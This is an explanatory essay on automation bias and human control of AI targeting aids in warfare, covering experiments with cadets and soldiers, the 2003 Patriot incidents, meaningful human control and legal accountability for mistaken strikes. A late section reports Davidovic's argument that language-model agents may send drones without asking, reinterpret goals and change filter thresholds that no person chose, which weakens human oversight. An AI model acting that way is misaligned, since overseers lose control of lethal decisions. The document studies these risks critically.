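Improving the software does not always reduce mistaken strikes. In a 2016 review of research on automation bias, Lyell and Coiera found that people made significantly more automation bias errors when the automation was consistently very accurate than when its accuracy varied. Kahn and colleagues conclude that higher accuracy can make automation bias more likely.

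In the earlier example of 1,000 recommendations, 100 were wrong and careful reviewers rejected 80 of them, so 20 errors got through. Now suppose the developers halve the number of wrong recommendations to 50. The reviewers find mistakes so rarely that they stop looking hard, and reject only 25. That lets 25 errors through, five more than before, even though the software makes half as many. To let fewer than 20 through, the reviewers would have to catch more than 60% of the remaining mistakes.

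Reviewers may find it difficult to catch errors even if they try. A reviewer who sees one wrong recommendation in 20 gets less practice at spotting them than one who sees one in 10. The remaining mistakes may also be harder to notice, because developers tend to remove the obvious ones first. Kahn and colleagues point out that AI errors are now often plausible but false outputs. For example, a reviewer would easily notice a cow labelled "launcher" but could miss the same label on a long truck under a tarpaulin.

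### The West Point experiment

Kahn and colleagues tested for both biases in future US Army officers. In May 2025 they emailed a survey to 529 West Point cadets taking a compulsory international relations course, and 236 completed it for a tiny amount of course credit. The researchers compared the cadets with 702 civilians from an earlier survey in nine countries, all aged 25 or under and with some university education.

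Participants decided whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from the taper of its wings and the shapes of its wing tips and tail. After five practice rounds with feedback and no time limit, they judged ten aircraft, with either 10 or 7 seconds for each. The images hid some of the features partly or completely, and the last five rounds were harder than the first five.

After each answer, participants usually received advice from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could then keep or change their answer. They read that the adviser either had "undergone extensive testing and training" for the task or was still in training. The researchers randomly varied the type of adviser, its description and whether the advice was right. In some rounds, participants received no advice and could not change their answer.

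Kahn and colleagues measured the two biases using only the easier rounds with AI advice, in which participants could check the aircraft against a guide. In the harder rounds, an image could completely hide one of the three features, so participants could not verify the advice, and following it would have been weak evidence of bias.

| Easier rounds with AI advice | Cadets | Civilians |
|---|---|---|
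| Number of trials | 516 | 1,592 |
| Times a participant switched to wrong advice | 20 | 143 |
| As a share of all these trials | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Model estimate for trials with wrong advice | 8.3% | 18.2% |

The two sets of percentages differ mainly because they have different denominators. The lower figures include every trial in the table, although the advice was right in about half of them. The higher figures are model estimates that cover only the trials with wrong advice, which roughly doubles the rates. They also adjust for age, sex, practice scores, and knowledge of and attitudes to AI. The higher figures are the better guide to how often someone will accept the software's mistakes, but they are uncertain, particularly for the cadets, whose true rate could plausibly be from about 4% to 12%. For the civilians the range is 15% to 21%.

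### Problems with the aversion figures

Kahn and colleagues also report algorithm aversion in 44.4% of the cadets' trials and 45.1% of the civilians', which would make it far more common than automation bias. These figures are probably much too high, because the researchers counted advice as followed only if the participant changed their answer to match it. The published counts imply that they recorded aversion when a cadet correctly identified an aircraft, learned that the AI agreed and kept the answer.

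The AI's advice was right in roughly 258 of the cadets' 516 trials, and the researchers recorded algorithm aversion in 229 of those. In the practice rounds, the cadets had been right 77% of the time. If their first answers in these trials were equally accurate, the AI agreed with an already correct answer in about 199 of the 258. Even if only 60% of their first answers were right, it did so in about 155. Most of the 229 apparent rejections were therefore probably cadets keeping a correct answer.

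The same coding seems to understate agreement with the machine's mistakes. If a participant's first answer was wrong and the AI gave the same wrong answer, the coding counted a participant who kept that answer as having correctly rejected the advice. A better measure would use only trials in which the advice contradicted the first answer, because participants have to choose between the two only in those trials.

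The paper also gives inconsistent figures for how often people changed their answers overall. The text reports 11.6% for civilians and 6.5% for cadets, while the summary tables report about twice as much, 23% and 14%, and the paper does not explain the difference. On either set of figures, the cadets switched little more than half as often as the civilians. This supports the finding that the cadets resisted advice more, but some of the advice they resisted may have been good.

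### Why the cadets followed less wrong advice

Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and exposure to AI helped the cadets. The cadets knew more about AI than the civilians did and were more enthusiastic about its benefits, but also more worried about its dangers. On balance they disagreed that AI is more accurate than people, whereas the civilians agreed. They also changed their answers nearly twice as often for an extensively tested adviser as for one still in training, while the civilians hardly distinguished between the two.

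The cadets' preference for the better-tested adviser is some evidence that they take a system's testing record into account, which calibrated reliance requires. In the experiment, however, the researchers made the advice right or wrong at random, whatever the adviser's description, so the preference did not benefit the cadets, though they had no way of knowing that.

The explanation based on knowledge of AI has a more serious weakness. In the model, neither participants' background in AI nor their attitude to it predicted how often they followed wrong advice. Being at West Point did, but the model cannot isolate which aspect of West Point mattered, and Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot prove training was the cause.

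Skill at the task could be part of the explanation. The civilians got only 52% of the practice rounds right, barely better than chance, and someone who is guessing has good reason to take advice from a system said to have been extensively tested. In the statistical model, practice scores did not predict errors, but five rounds are a crude measure of skill, so adjusting for the scores may not have removed the effect of skill.

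It is also unclear whether the errors had much to do with automation. The civilians changed their answers after 12.1% of AI recommendations and 11.1% of human ones, and the cadets after 6.5% and 6.1%. Neither difference was statistically significant. The experiment may mainly have measured willingness to take advice, whether it came from an AI or a person.

A typical cadet finished the survey in 12 minutes, with no lives at stake and without the fatigue or demands from superiors that an approver may face. The civilians took it in 2022, three years before the cadets, and AI became much more familiar in the meantime. The experiment also could not measure errors of omission, because participants could revise an answer only if they had received advice. It is useful evidence that a group of trainee officers resisted wrong advice better than young civilians did, but a commander cannot use it to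 predict how many bad recommendations an officer will catch during a war.

### A little knowledge of AI

Horowitz and Kahn (2023) surveyed about 9,000 civilian adults for *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, to study how knowledge of AI affects reliance on it. They combined each participant's knowledge of AI, familiarity with it and experience using it into one score, then measured how often participants changed their answers after advice from AI. Participants with the lowest scores changed their answers 20% of the time, compared with 25% for those with moderate scores and 16% for those with the highest.

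Horowitz and Kahn interpret this as a version of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate their understanding of it. On this view, complete beginners distrust AI, people with some knowledge trust it too much, and people who know a lot understand its limits better. If so, a short course on AI could make officers more likely to trust it too much, at least at first. That would be a problem for the responsible-AI frameworks, which mostly rely on training to prevent automation bias.

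The switching rates alone do not show this, because changing an answer can correct a mistake as well as introduce one. The accuracy of the switches is more relevant. Among people who had done badly in practice, it rose from about 50% to nearly 70% as background in AI increased, which suggests that those with more background were better at telling when to take the advice. But three-quarters of all participants scored below about 0.31 on an index of AI background that ran up to 0.86, so the results for people who knew a lot about AI depend on a small part of the sample.

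Confidence in one's own ability also mattered. People who got every practice round wrong changed their answers after more than 25% of AI recommendations, compared with 18% for those with a perfect practice score. But people with perfect scores were more willing to defer to a human analyst with extensive testing and training, changing their answers about 24% of the time, than to a well-prepared AI.

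### Soldiers who distrust or ignore the software

For *Black Box Warfare* (2026), Yahli Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross built a replica of a real targeting aid and tested it on serving Israeli military personnel. The abstract, reproduced in Schneier's *AI for Military Support* (2026), reports two experiments with 2,015 participants in all. According to Shereshevsky's *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026), participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than from the software. The gap was largest when many civilians were at risk, and it disappeared when participants received more detailed information. The researchers found no evidence of automation bias.

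This study had a much larger sample of military personnel than the West Point study, and its task was closer to real targeting. But aversion may not be the reason people approve fewer strikes when software recommends them. If the intelligence officers are right more often than the software, or if their mistakes are easier to predict, a calibrated approver should treat the two differently, and should be most careful where a mistake would kill the most civilians. Adding detail improves decisions only if it helps people tell right recommendations from wrong ones, since an explanation that made every recommendation more persuasive would also close the gap in approvals.

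The results also seem to conflict with reports from Gaza that some units accepted a listing by Lavender without further evidence, but both could be true. *The Use of Military AI Tools vs. “Traditional” Decision-Making in Targeting Processes*, from the University of Haifa, describes the research as an experimental survey in which participants made simulated decisions. A person who is suspicious of software in a survey may still accept its output when superiors want a certain number of targets every day, as they reportedly did in Gaza. Shereshevsky stresses that this is a single study with clear limitations.

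In *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues tested whether labels imitating those of recognition software affected decisions to shoot. In 2024 they showed 81 Australian officer cadets short films of a person approaching or passing friendly soldiers. Each cadet watched 12 clips, controlled a simulated gun with a mouse, and had orders to fire only after positively identifying hostile intent. Some clips had labels, which could be correct or incorrect, and others had none. The labels made no statistically significant difference to whether the cadets chose correctly.

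In one set of films, the person carried either a rifle or a camera. The published model implies that in the clearer footage, cadets made the right choice about 93% of the time when it was a rifle but only about 29% of the time when it was a camera, meaning they usually shot the person with the camera. Correct labels from the software did not noticeably reduce these mistakes, so cadets who ignored them may have made errors they could have avoided. Dobos and colleagues had warned the cadets that labels could be wrong, which may have led some to disregard them altogether. With only 81 participants, the study could also have missed a modest effect.

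Holbrook and colleagues found the opposite in two experiments published in 2024, also on simulated decisions to kill. Participants saw a rapid series of images marked as enemies or civilians, then saw one image again without its mark. They had to say whether it showed an enemy or a civilian and whether to fire a missile. A robot then agreed or disagreed with them at random. When it disagreed, they changed their minds more than half the time, and their accuracy fell from about 70% to about 50%.

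The studies differed in what participants could check. The Australian cadets could see the person on the screen and trusted what they saw. Holbrook's participants had only a fading memory of the mark, so they had little evidence to check the robot's opinion against. The West Point study fits this pattern, since cadets who could compare the aircraft with a guide seldom accepted a wrong identification. An approver who receives a name that software has picked from phone records is closer to Holbrook's participants, unless someone also supplies independent evidence. The comparison is only suggestive, because Holbrook's participants were not soldiers and the tasks differed in many other ways.

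Senior US officers' trust in military AI varied with the system's features and how it was used. *AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) reports an October 2023 survey of senior officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges. Each officer read nine descriptions of a military AI technology in an imaginary war and rated their trust in it. Features such as the technology's precision and the number of civilians it killed varied at random. On a scale from 0 to 1, average trust was 0.70 for the most precise systems and 0.59 for the least precise. It was 0.68 when humans and AI shared control and 0.59 when the AI was fully autonomous. Trust fell to 0.47 when civilian deaths were highest, and rose with international oversight.

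These officers evidently did not trust AI blindly. One wrote, "I will never fully trust AI, no matter how good it is." But Lushenko measured what officers said about hypothetical systems, without giving them any advice to accept or reject. What people say about trust can differ from how they act. The tired participants in the sonar experiment said they trusted the software less, but kept accepting many of its wrong cues. Lushenko also notes that the survey did not reproduce the anxiety or lack of sleep of a real crisis.

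### The Patriot incidents of 2003

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American Patriot air-defence batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three aircrew. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007), a review for the Army Research Laboratory, explains that Patriot had misclassified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar, and the F/A-18 as a ballistic missile. Patriot was not AI in the modern sense and did much more than give advice, but its operators still had to catch the software's mistakes.

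Such mistakes were very rare relative to the number of aircraft in the sky. The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the US defence secretary, counted about 41,000 coalition flights in 30 days, so Patriot shot down roughly one in every 20,000. But Iraq fired only nine ballistic missiles at areas that Patriot was defending. American units fired 11 times, and two of those (18%) were at friendly aircraft. This is the same base-rate problem as with the 10,000 men, since nearly everything in the sky was friendly.

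Hawley identifies automation bias among the operators. The general who commissioned his research had complained that they had "absolute trust in automation" and did not understand what their displays showed. Official investigators found that training relied on rote drills rather than judgement. The Army's board of inquiry called the system "too lethal" for crews "trained to such a limited standard". Inexperienced people often held the key positions.

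However, Hawley warns against blaming the operators too much. The Army had taught them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system "without question". Tests had already shown that Patriot could misclassify aircraft, but the crews' training and procedures never reflected this. Patriot's apparent success against Iraqi Scud missiles in the 1991 Gulf War had also strengthened the belief that it would not confuse an aircraft with a missile. Given what the operators had been told, their trust was not obviously unreasonable.

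They also had few ways of checking. The electronic system meant to identify friendly aircraft performed "very poorly", as it had in many training exercises, and the Defense Science Board was puzzled that nobody had fixed it. Links between Patriot and other air-defence systems were so weak that a battery could be "very much alone". Even its closest connection, to its battalion headquarters, was sometimes poor.

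Whether reliance on the software was justified therefore depends on who was relying on it. The Army relied on Patriot more than the test results warranted, and had the information to know better. An individual operator, who had neither the test results nor a dependable second source, may have been following the best evidence available. Kahn and colleagues similarly attribute mistakes to the organisation's decisions, not to an operator's bias, when official procedures call for more trust in an algorithm than its accuracy justifies.

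The distinction affects what would have prevented the deaths. Telling the crews to be more sceptical might have saved the two aircraft, but it could also have made them hesitate over the nine real missiles, all of which they engaged successfully or probably successfully. The crews needed to know which kinds of aircraft the software tended to misclassify, and they needed another way to identify them. Without that, an operator who doubted the screen would have had to go against their training very quickly and with little evidence for the doubt.

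## Independence from the machine and from the chain of command

The Patriot operators had little basis for forming their own view. The captain of the USS *Sides* judged the Iranian airliner correctly, but he did not control the missiles, which were on another ship. An independent approver needs both a view that does not come from the recommendation and the ability to act on that view.

Formal authority to refuse is therefore not enough for independence. Independence also differs from the sense of agency, the feeling of causing and controlling one's own actions. A major who approves forty of the software's recommendations in a row may still feel fully in control.

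### How much independence soldiers ever had

Soldiers are legally required to follow orders and to disobey illegal ones, as Caspar, Lo Bue and colleagues point out in *The effect of military training on the sense of agency* (2020). The major does not choose the war, its objectives or the priority given to launchers, but does judge narrower questions, such as whether this truck is a launcher and whether the likely harm is excessive. Judging the truck independently does not defy the commander, who wants launchers destroyed and gains nothing from hitting a farm vehicle. Independence and obedience conflict mainly when a superior wants a quick answer or a certain number of strikes, or insists on an attack that the major considers unlawful.

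Researchers cannot ethically test whether officers would refuse an unlawful strike, but they have tested whether people refuse orders to hurt someone. Tricoche, Rovai and colleagues (2025), in *Neuro-cognitive specificities in prosocial disobedience*, compared 53 Belgian officer cadets with 56 civilians. An experimenter repeatedly told each participant to give another person an electric shock, and each shock earned €0.05. The other person was an actor, and the shocks were not painful. The cadets refused less often than the civilians.

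In pilot tests nobody had refused, because participants thought refusing would spoil the study, so the researchers told everyone explicitly that they did not have to obey. This gives some support to The Cove's practice of reminding officers that they can say no. The comparison with civilians is less secure, because the cadets could not accept extra income and gave their earnings to charity. Some may have felt that each shock raised money for the charity.

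### A second check on the same data

Software can limit an approver's independence before they start to think, because they see only what passed the filter. *Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem* (Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini, 2026) connects this with a habit that Daniel Kahneman called "what you see is all there is". People build the best story they can from the information in front of them and neglect what is missing. A reviewer can easily see the targets on a list but has to work to find reasons for rejecting one.

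The value of adding a second reviewer depends on what that reviewer can see. In the earlier example of 1,000 recommendations, careful review missed 20 of the 100 errors, while hurried review missed 80.

Suppose a careful reviewer catches 80 of 100 errors, and a second person checks everything the first approved. If the second reviewer has separate evidence, such as patrol reports, and also catches 80% of the errors, only 4 remain. But if the first reviewer missed 15 of the 20 because nothing on the screen revealed them, a second reviewer looking at the same screen can catch at most the other 5, and 15 will remain however many people look at it. Even with separate evidence, two hurried reviewers who each catch 20% of the errors they receive leave 64, more than three times as many as one careful reviewer.

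Lavender reportedly made errors in about 10% of cases, so Amoroso and colleagues argue that Israel accepted the "virtual certainty" of hitting people it could not lawfully attack. But certainty seems the wrong test, because over thousands of decisions even careful review will miss some errors, with or without AI. The more important questions are how many errors remain and whether the force could feasibly have caught more of them.

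### Advice that comes first

A recommendation can also change how an approver interprets evidence on the screen. A high rate of agreement does not prove this, since a perfect reviewer of a system that is right 97% of the time would agree with it 97% of the time. Prison officials in Catalonia reportedly disagree with RisCanvi, software that predicts reoffending, in only 3.2% of cases, although only 18% of the inmates it rates as high-risk reoffend. These figures do not prove blind trust, because the first covers all inmates and the second only those rated high-risk. To detect dependence, researchers have to vary the advice while keeping the evidence the same.

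*The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) reports two online experiments. In the first, 150 people in Spain read three criminal cases, each with seven witness statements pointing towards either guilt or innocence, and rated the probability of guilt as high, medium or low. One group saw a rating from a supposed AI system, confirmed or changed it, and then gave their own judgement. The other group gave their own judgement first, then saw the AI's rating and confirmed or changed it. The researchers had invented the AI's ratings, and in the third case the rating always contradicted the witnesses.

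In the second experiment, 260 Spanish speakers from several countries judged nine cases with clearer evidence. The AI was wrong in three of them. This time participants gave their own judgement on a scale from 0 (low probability of guilt) to 100 (high).

| Cases in which the AI was wrong | Judged first | Saw the AI's rating first |
|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1: own judgement correct | 66.2% | 36.8% |
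| Experiment 1: correct when confirming or changing the AI's rating | 43.2% | 34.2% |
| Experiment 2: average guilt score when witnesses suggested innocence | 18.1 | 28.2 |
| Experiment 2: average guilt score when witnesses suggested guilt | 79.8 | 70.8 |
| Experiment 2: correct in all three cases when confirming or changing the AI's rating | 31.3% | 29.5% |

People judged more accurately before they saw the wrong advice, but committing to a judgement first did not protect them from it. In the first experiment, their accuracy fell from 66.2% to 43.2% once they saw the wrong rating, and this final accuracy was not significantly better than the other group's.

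Few of them adopted the AI's view. In the first experiment, only 10 of the 74 people who had judged first ended up with its wrong rating, while 32 chose "medium". The advice seems to have made many of them unsure. That uncertainty might lead an officer inclined to approve a strike to take a useful second look, but it might also lead one who had rightly rejected the target to let the strike go ahead.

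Correct advice helped in the first experiment, where 63.2% of participants who saw it before judging got both of the other cases right, compared with 35.1% of those who judged before seeing it. The difference disappeared in the second experiment. Agudo and colleagues suggest that correct advice helps less than one might expect, while wrong advice does real harm. This may be partly because the cases were easy, and good advice adds little when the evidence already points clearly one way.

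The participants were laypeople judging written cases, and they did not know that the AI was wrong a third of the time. Officers who knew a system's record might resist its errors better. Even so, the results are a reason for caution about having officers estimate civilian deaths before they see the software's figure, because they may abandon their own estimate once they see it. The main value of the estimate may be that, if it is recorded, others can see that the officer and the software disagreed.

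### When refusing is costly

An approver may form an independent view and still not act on it. Amoroso and colleagues describe a reviewer who expects personal blame if an override goes wrong, but who can blame the AI after following a bad recommendation. Suppose wrongly refusing a target would hurt an officer's career three times as much as wrongly approving one. An officer who cared only about their career would then refuse only if the chance that the recommendation was wrong exceeded 75%. If that chance were 60%, the officer would approve the strike despite believing that the recommendation was probably wrong.

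Real officers also care about the people they might kill, but incentives can still change what they do in doubtful cases. One anonymous Israeli source told *+972* that "we are judged according to how many targets we manage to generate". Amoroso and colleagues add that subordinates may copy role models who readily accept the software's advice. An officer in such a unit would still have formal authority to refuse, but using it would mean standing out from colleagues and falling behind on output.

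### The feeling of being in control

Orders can also weaken people's sense that an action is their own. Caspar and colleagues had Belgian cadets and civilian students give painful shocks for money, sometimes by choice and sometimes on an experimenter's orders. Each key press set off a tone after a short delay, and participants estimated how long the delay was. People usually perceive the delay as shorter when they act voluntarily, so researchers treat shorter estimates as a sign of a stronger sense of agency.

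The 39 civilians had a stronger sense of agency when they chose freely than when they obeyed. The 38 junior cadets showed no such difference because their sense of agency was weak even when they chose freely. In a second study, 30 senior cadets responded much as the civilians had, while 27 privates and another group of junior cadets did not. Caspar and colleagues think that officer training, with its emphasis on personal responsibility, may strengthen the sense of agency. But they compared different people at different stages rather than following the same people through training. Tricoche and colleagues mention two studies that found no difference between officer cadets and civilians.

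Even the senior cadets had a weaker sense of agency when they followed orders. *Only giving orders?* reports that this effect does not depend on the status of the person giving the order. Measurements of agency need careful interpretation, since *Influence of voluntary action and outcome valence on the sense of agency* found that time estimates and people's own reports of control responded to different things.

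AI advice may have a similar effect. In *The Impact of Time Constraints on Moral Decision-Making During Human-AI Interaction*, Salatino, Prével and colleagues (2025) asked 36 Belgian cadets and officers to play drone operators and decide whether to attack. On a scale from −100 to 100, participants rated their responsibility at 69.1 on average with AI advice and 75.2 without it. Their ratings were also slightly lower when they had four seconds to decide instead of fifteen.

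Salatino and colleagues report only one effect on attacks, which came from the type of scenario. Participants attacked 96% of the time when there were enemies and no civilians at risk, and 60% of the time in moral dilemmas. With AI, they apparently felt a little less responsible but did not attack more or less often. A survey of how responsible officers feel would therefore be a poor way to find out whether they judge independently.

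### Meaningful human control

The demand for meaningful human control, rather than just formal approval, comes from the debate about autonomous weapons, where Richard Moyes of the British organisation Article 36 introduced the phrase. According to Amoroso and Tamburrini's *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems*, the group wanted international law to require such control over each individual attack. The group gave little detail about what would count as meaningful.

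In 2018 the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed two conditions for "meaningful human control". A system must respond to the moral reasons that matter in the situation, and its actions must be traceable to a person who understands their moral significance. UN experts now speak of "context-appropriate human judgment and control". Wood (2026), in *Autonomous and AI-enabled systems*, suggests that some states had come to see the older phrase as too political, but finds that the underlying idea has survived.

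Decision support long received less attention in this debate because a person makes the final decision. Dorsey and Bo (2025), in *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle*, question the assumption that software is harmless if it merely assists people. Amoroso and colleagues extend the requirement of meaningful control to such software. They require that the person be able to check whether the software has perceived the scene correctly, reach a considered judgement about its recommendation, foresee the likely effects of acting on it, and filter the software's information and advice. They also expect this person to catch failures that the software cannot detect.

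The major cannot check the label from the screen, and so does not meet this standard. But a strict reading would also forbid commanders to rely on a distant scout's report, as they always have. A more workable reading requires that someone with separate evidence has checked the software's perception, and that the approver knows whether this happened.

Such checks take time. A nuclear missile may arrive in less than 30 minutes, and some proponents of AI in early warning hope that faster detection will give leaders longer to decide. Amoroso and colleagues reply that people would have to verify the AI's warning because a false alarm would be so dangerous, and that verification could use up the time saved.

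### Agency shared between people and machines

Bode (2025), in *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain*, doubts that "control" is the right word, because it suggests that people influence machines but not the reverse. Bode describes agency, the ability to make choices and act, as distributed between people and machines. Depending on the arrangement, either people's choices or the software's output may have the most influence on the result. A person who appears only at the end may be "ornamental". Pfaff (2026), in *Fighting with Data*, published by the US Army War College, similarly argues that AI-enabled command systems redistribute cognition across a network of people and machines.

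This describes the farm case well. A change in the commander's priorities, the filter's threshold, the software's label or the major's decision might have changed the result. *Ensuring the exercise of human agency in AI-based military systems* (2025) argues that people must build human agency into every stage of a system's life, from before development to review after use. Nadibaidze and Bode (2026), in *Strengthening Human Agency in the Military Domain*, offer policymakers, developers and users a practical toolkit for doing so.

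The idea does not settle how much human influence is enough. Bode proposes that armed forces map where people and software each shape decisions, then judge which arrangements are acceptable. Bode also suggests that letting software dominate may be less of a problem when it processes data than when it nominates targets. That distinction is hard to maintain if the data processing largely determines which targets the software nominates.

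### Agents that choose the evidence

In *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?*, Davidovic (2026) argues that this happens with agents based on large language models. Such an agent combines a language model with tools and a memory. It breaks an instruction into steps, carries them out, checks the results and continues until it has met the goal. A commander could tell it in plain language that one of several trucks may be carrying a hostage and ask which one. Davidovic found no public evidence that Lattice, a battle-management platform from the American company Anduril, runs on such agents, but expects armed forces to use them increasingly for this kind of work.

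Davidovic identifies four features that make these agents useful and also move judgements from people to software. The farm examples in the table are hypothetical.

| Feature | What an agent might do at the farm | What people might no longer decide |
|---|---|---|
| Initiative | Send a second drone, or skip it, without asking | When the evidence is sufficient and when to consult someone |
| Interpretation | Treat a patrol's note about "heavy vehicles" as support for the launcher label | What an ambiguous report means |
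| Pursuit of goals | Turn "protect the bridge" into a search for launchers, then reorder its tasks | What the commander's intention requires |
| Memory | Accept a lower score because tarpaulins hid launchers last week | Which earlier cases are relevant |

Davidovic argues that human judgement matters only if it helps to explain why a strike happened. How a person or an agent combined the data explains much of why one truck was hit and not another. If an agent combined it, the approver's judgement explains little. Davidovic compares the approver to a prosecutor whom the police tell that a suspect owns the right kind of gun and that someone similar was near the scene, but not that the suspect has an alibi supported by video. The missing alibi explains the wrongful charge far better than the prosecutor's signature does.

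Davidovic considers the reply that people exercise judgement earlier, when they build and test the agent. But an agent can replan and draw on new memories, so it may eventually do things that neither the developer's intention nor the commander's explains. People could also monitor it in real time, but they would need another AI system to keep up with the volume of processing, and that system's work would again involve interpretation. Davidovic concludes that final sign-off in such cases is "little more than window-dressing".

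The prosecutor example may apply too broadly, because the police in it are human and the problem it describes is therefore not specific to AI. A prosecutor can also ask about an alibi, and if she then drops the charge, her judgement explains the outcome. The same would be true of a major who sent a patrol to the farm and then refused the strike. The argument is strongest against approvers whose only source is the agent's output.

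Its more distinctive point is that an agent might change the software's standards, such as the score below which the filter discards detections, from one night to the next without anyone having decided that it should. In the original farm case, a person chose that score, and others can ask why.

### Control in advance

Wood argues that people can control a weapon without watching it at the moment of attack. Suppose an autonomous anti-tank weapon cannot reliably tell tanks from bulldozers or heavy farm machinery. The user can keep it away from farmland, or use it at night when farmers are unlikely to be out. They can also limit its range and how long it stays active, and require several sensors to agree. Someone who understands the weapon and sets such limits is using it to carry out their own intention, even though they cannot intervene later. Wood calls a weapon used this way a "will-extending"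 system.

This does not answer Davidovic, because Wood does not defend the person who signs off on a recommendation. Wood treats decision support as the typical "will-offloading" system, partly because the software makes its recommendation first and the person then tends to defer to it. On this account, a person may have better control over a carefully limited autonomous weapon than over a strike they approved on a machine's recommendation.

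If Wood means that people usually defer to decision support, that view is too pessimistic. Agudo and colleagues found that wrong advice reduced accuracy, but only 25 of the 150 people in their first experiment accepted it outright. Automation bias did not appear in the Israeli experiments with a replica targeting aid. Wood accepts that design and training can make a large difference.

Wood and Davidovic disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Davidovic accepts that some human judgement can come before deployment, but thinks that agents put too much distance between that judgement and the outcome. Wood assumes competent users who can foresee roughly what a system will do, and excludes systems that learn in the field. An agent that changes its standards as its memory grows raises much the same problem as those systems, even if its model doesn't change. Whether Wood's approach could work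 for agents therefore depends on whether people can set limits that the agent cannot reinterpret.

Some limits of this kind seem feasible. A commander could restrict an agent's recommendations to one valley, one night and vehicles that two different kinds of sensor have identified. Ordinary code, rather than a language model, could enforce these restrictions. The commander could also require a new check of any nearby house. But if that check found a family, someone would still have to decide whether destroying the launcher justified the risk to them.

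## Accountability when a machine advised the decision

Suppose the major decides that the launcher is worth the risk. The strike kills four members of the displaced family, and the truck turns out to have been carrying animal feed. Relatives, a military investigator and a war crimes prosecutor would each mean something different when they asked who was responsible.

### Five kinds of responsibility

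| Kind | Who can bear it | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Moral responsibility | A person | Some control over what happened, and knowledge of what might follow or no good excuse for lacking it |
| Accountability | A person or organisation | A duty to explain the decision to an authority that can impose consequences |
| Criminal liability | A person | Conduct that the law makes a crime, with the state of mind the law specifies |
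| Command responsibility | A superior | A crime by subordinates that the superior knew or should have known about and failed to prevent or punish |
| State responsibility | A state | A breach of international law by its forces or officials |

The major might have to explain the strike to an investigator despite having done nothing wrong, which would be accountability without blame. The state could owe the relatives compensation even if no soldier had committed a crime, because a state at war is responsible for its forces' violations under a rule that dates from the Hague Convention of 1907. A commander who recklessly rushed the review might be to blame for the deaths but never have to explain anything to anyone.

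Responsible-AI frameworks seldom define which kind of responsibility they cover. Under the US military's AI principles, personnel remain responsible for their use of AI, which could mean that they deserve the blame, that they must explain themselves, or that they can be held criminally liable. This ambiguity makes it easy to conclude too quickly that nobody is responsible because nobody committed a crime.

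### Intent, knowledge and honest mistakes

Two of the war crimes in the Rome Statute, the founding treaty of the International Criminal Court, are especially relevant to air strikes. One is intentionally directing an attack at civilians or civilian objects. The other is launching an attack knowing that it will cause civilian harm clearly excessive compared with the expected military advantage.

A prosecutor would probably fail to get the major convicted of either crime. The major meant to hit a launcher, and the software had predicted one civilian death. Under the treaty, a mistake about the facts is a defence if the person therefore lacked the required intent or knowledge. The text does not require the mistake to be reasonable, so even a careless major could use this defence. The case would be different if the major had seen the family unloading the parked cars and approved the strike anyway.

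Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails*, a legal analysis of an American strike on an Iranian school, separates three questions that people often merge in public debate: whether a strike broke the law of war, whether it was a war crime, and whether a particular person is guilty. A force that fails to do everything feasible to verify a target has broken the law even if nobody meant to hit civilians. It is less clear whether an attack on a civilian building is unlawful in itself. On one view it is, whatever the attacker believed, but the United States holds that it is not if the attacker honestly and reasonably believed the building was a military target.

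Recklessness falls between intent and carelessness, and means knowing about a serious risk and going ahead anyway. The tribunal that tried Stanislav Galić for the attacks on Sarajevo held that wilful attacks on civilians include reckless ones, but not negligent ones. Lawyers disagree about whether the Rome Statute also covers reckless attacks, and many think it does not.

If recklessness is enough for criminal liability, an officer's liability depends heavily on what they know about the software. An officer who has read that its labels for covered vehicles are right only 60% of the time, and who strikes on the label alone, has knowingly taken a serious risk. But if superiors never tested the software, the officer using it may not realise the risk exists. An armed force could therefore protect its officers from prosecution by not finding out how often the software is wrong, although the state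 would still be neglecting its duty to take precautions.

Military discipline covers more conduct than the law of war crimes. Article 92 of the American military code makes it an offence to neglect a duty that the person knew or should have known about. Just Security points out that a prosecutor would only have to show that somebody had a duty to check and culpably failed to do it, not that anyone intended to hit a civilian object.

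There are good reasons to limit war crimes to intentional or at least reckless conduct. Officers who faced prison for every mistaken strike might hesitate when delay would get people killed, and would have a strong motive to hide their mistakes. But under this limit, relatives of people who died through carelessness will seldom see a trial.

### Command responsibility for a machine's recommendation

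A military commander can be guilty of a subordinate's crime without having ordered it. Under the Rome Statute, it is enough that the commander should have known about the crime and did not take reasonable steps to prevent or punish it. Just Security says the commander must have known or consciously disregarded clear information, but the treaty applies that stricter test to civilian superiors.

Even with the correct test, command responsibility hardly applies to the farm case, because it requires a crime by a subordinate. If the major made an honest mistake, there was no war crime for the commander to prevent. The software has no intentions, so it cannot have committed a crime either. Command responsibility in this strict sense is therefore least useful when everyone involved relied on bad advice in good faith.

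The Cove uses the term more broadly. Its article on an officer with ninety seconds to authorise a strike argues that Australian commanders must exercise command responsibility for recommendations that they "neither built nor reviewed, and cannot fully audit". The officer has no procedure for this, so improvises by asking the ally's intelligence cell a hastily composed question before authorising the strike. The strike goes well, but the officer thinks about it for six months. The article concludes that the officer was lucky and that the next officer might not be.

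The article relies on Articles 86 and 87 of the First Additional Protocol, which Australia has ratified. These provisions require commanders to prevent breaches of the law and to make sure their troops know their obligations, but they do not make a commander liable for a program's error. A commander who gives a targeting cell an unfamiliar tool and no procedure for checking its recommendations has arguably neglected these duties before the first recommendation arrives.

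### The accountability dilemma

The difficulty for armed forces that rely on an approver can be set out as an argument:

1. Under battlefield conditions, an approver sometimes has no real chance of noticing that a recommendation is wrong.
2. It is unfair to blame people for errors they had no real chance of noticing.
3. Nobody except the approver is answerable for the decision to strike.
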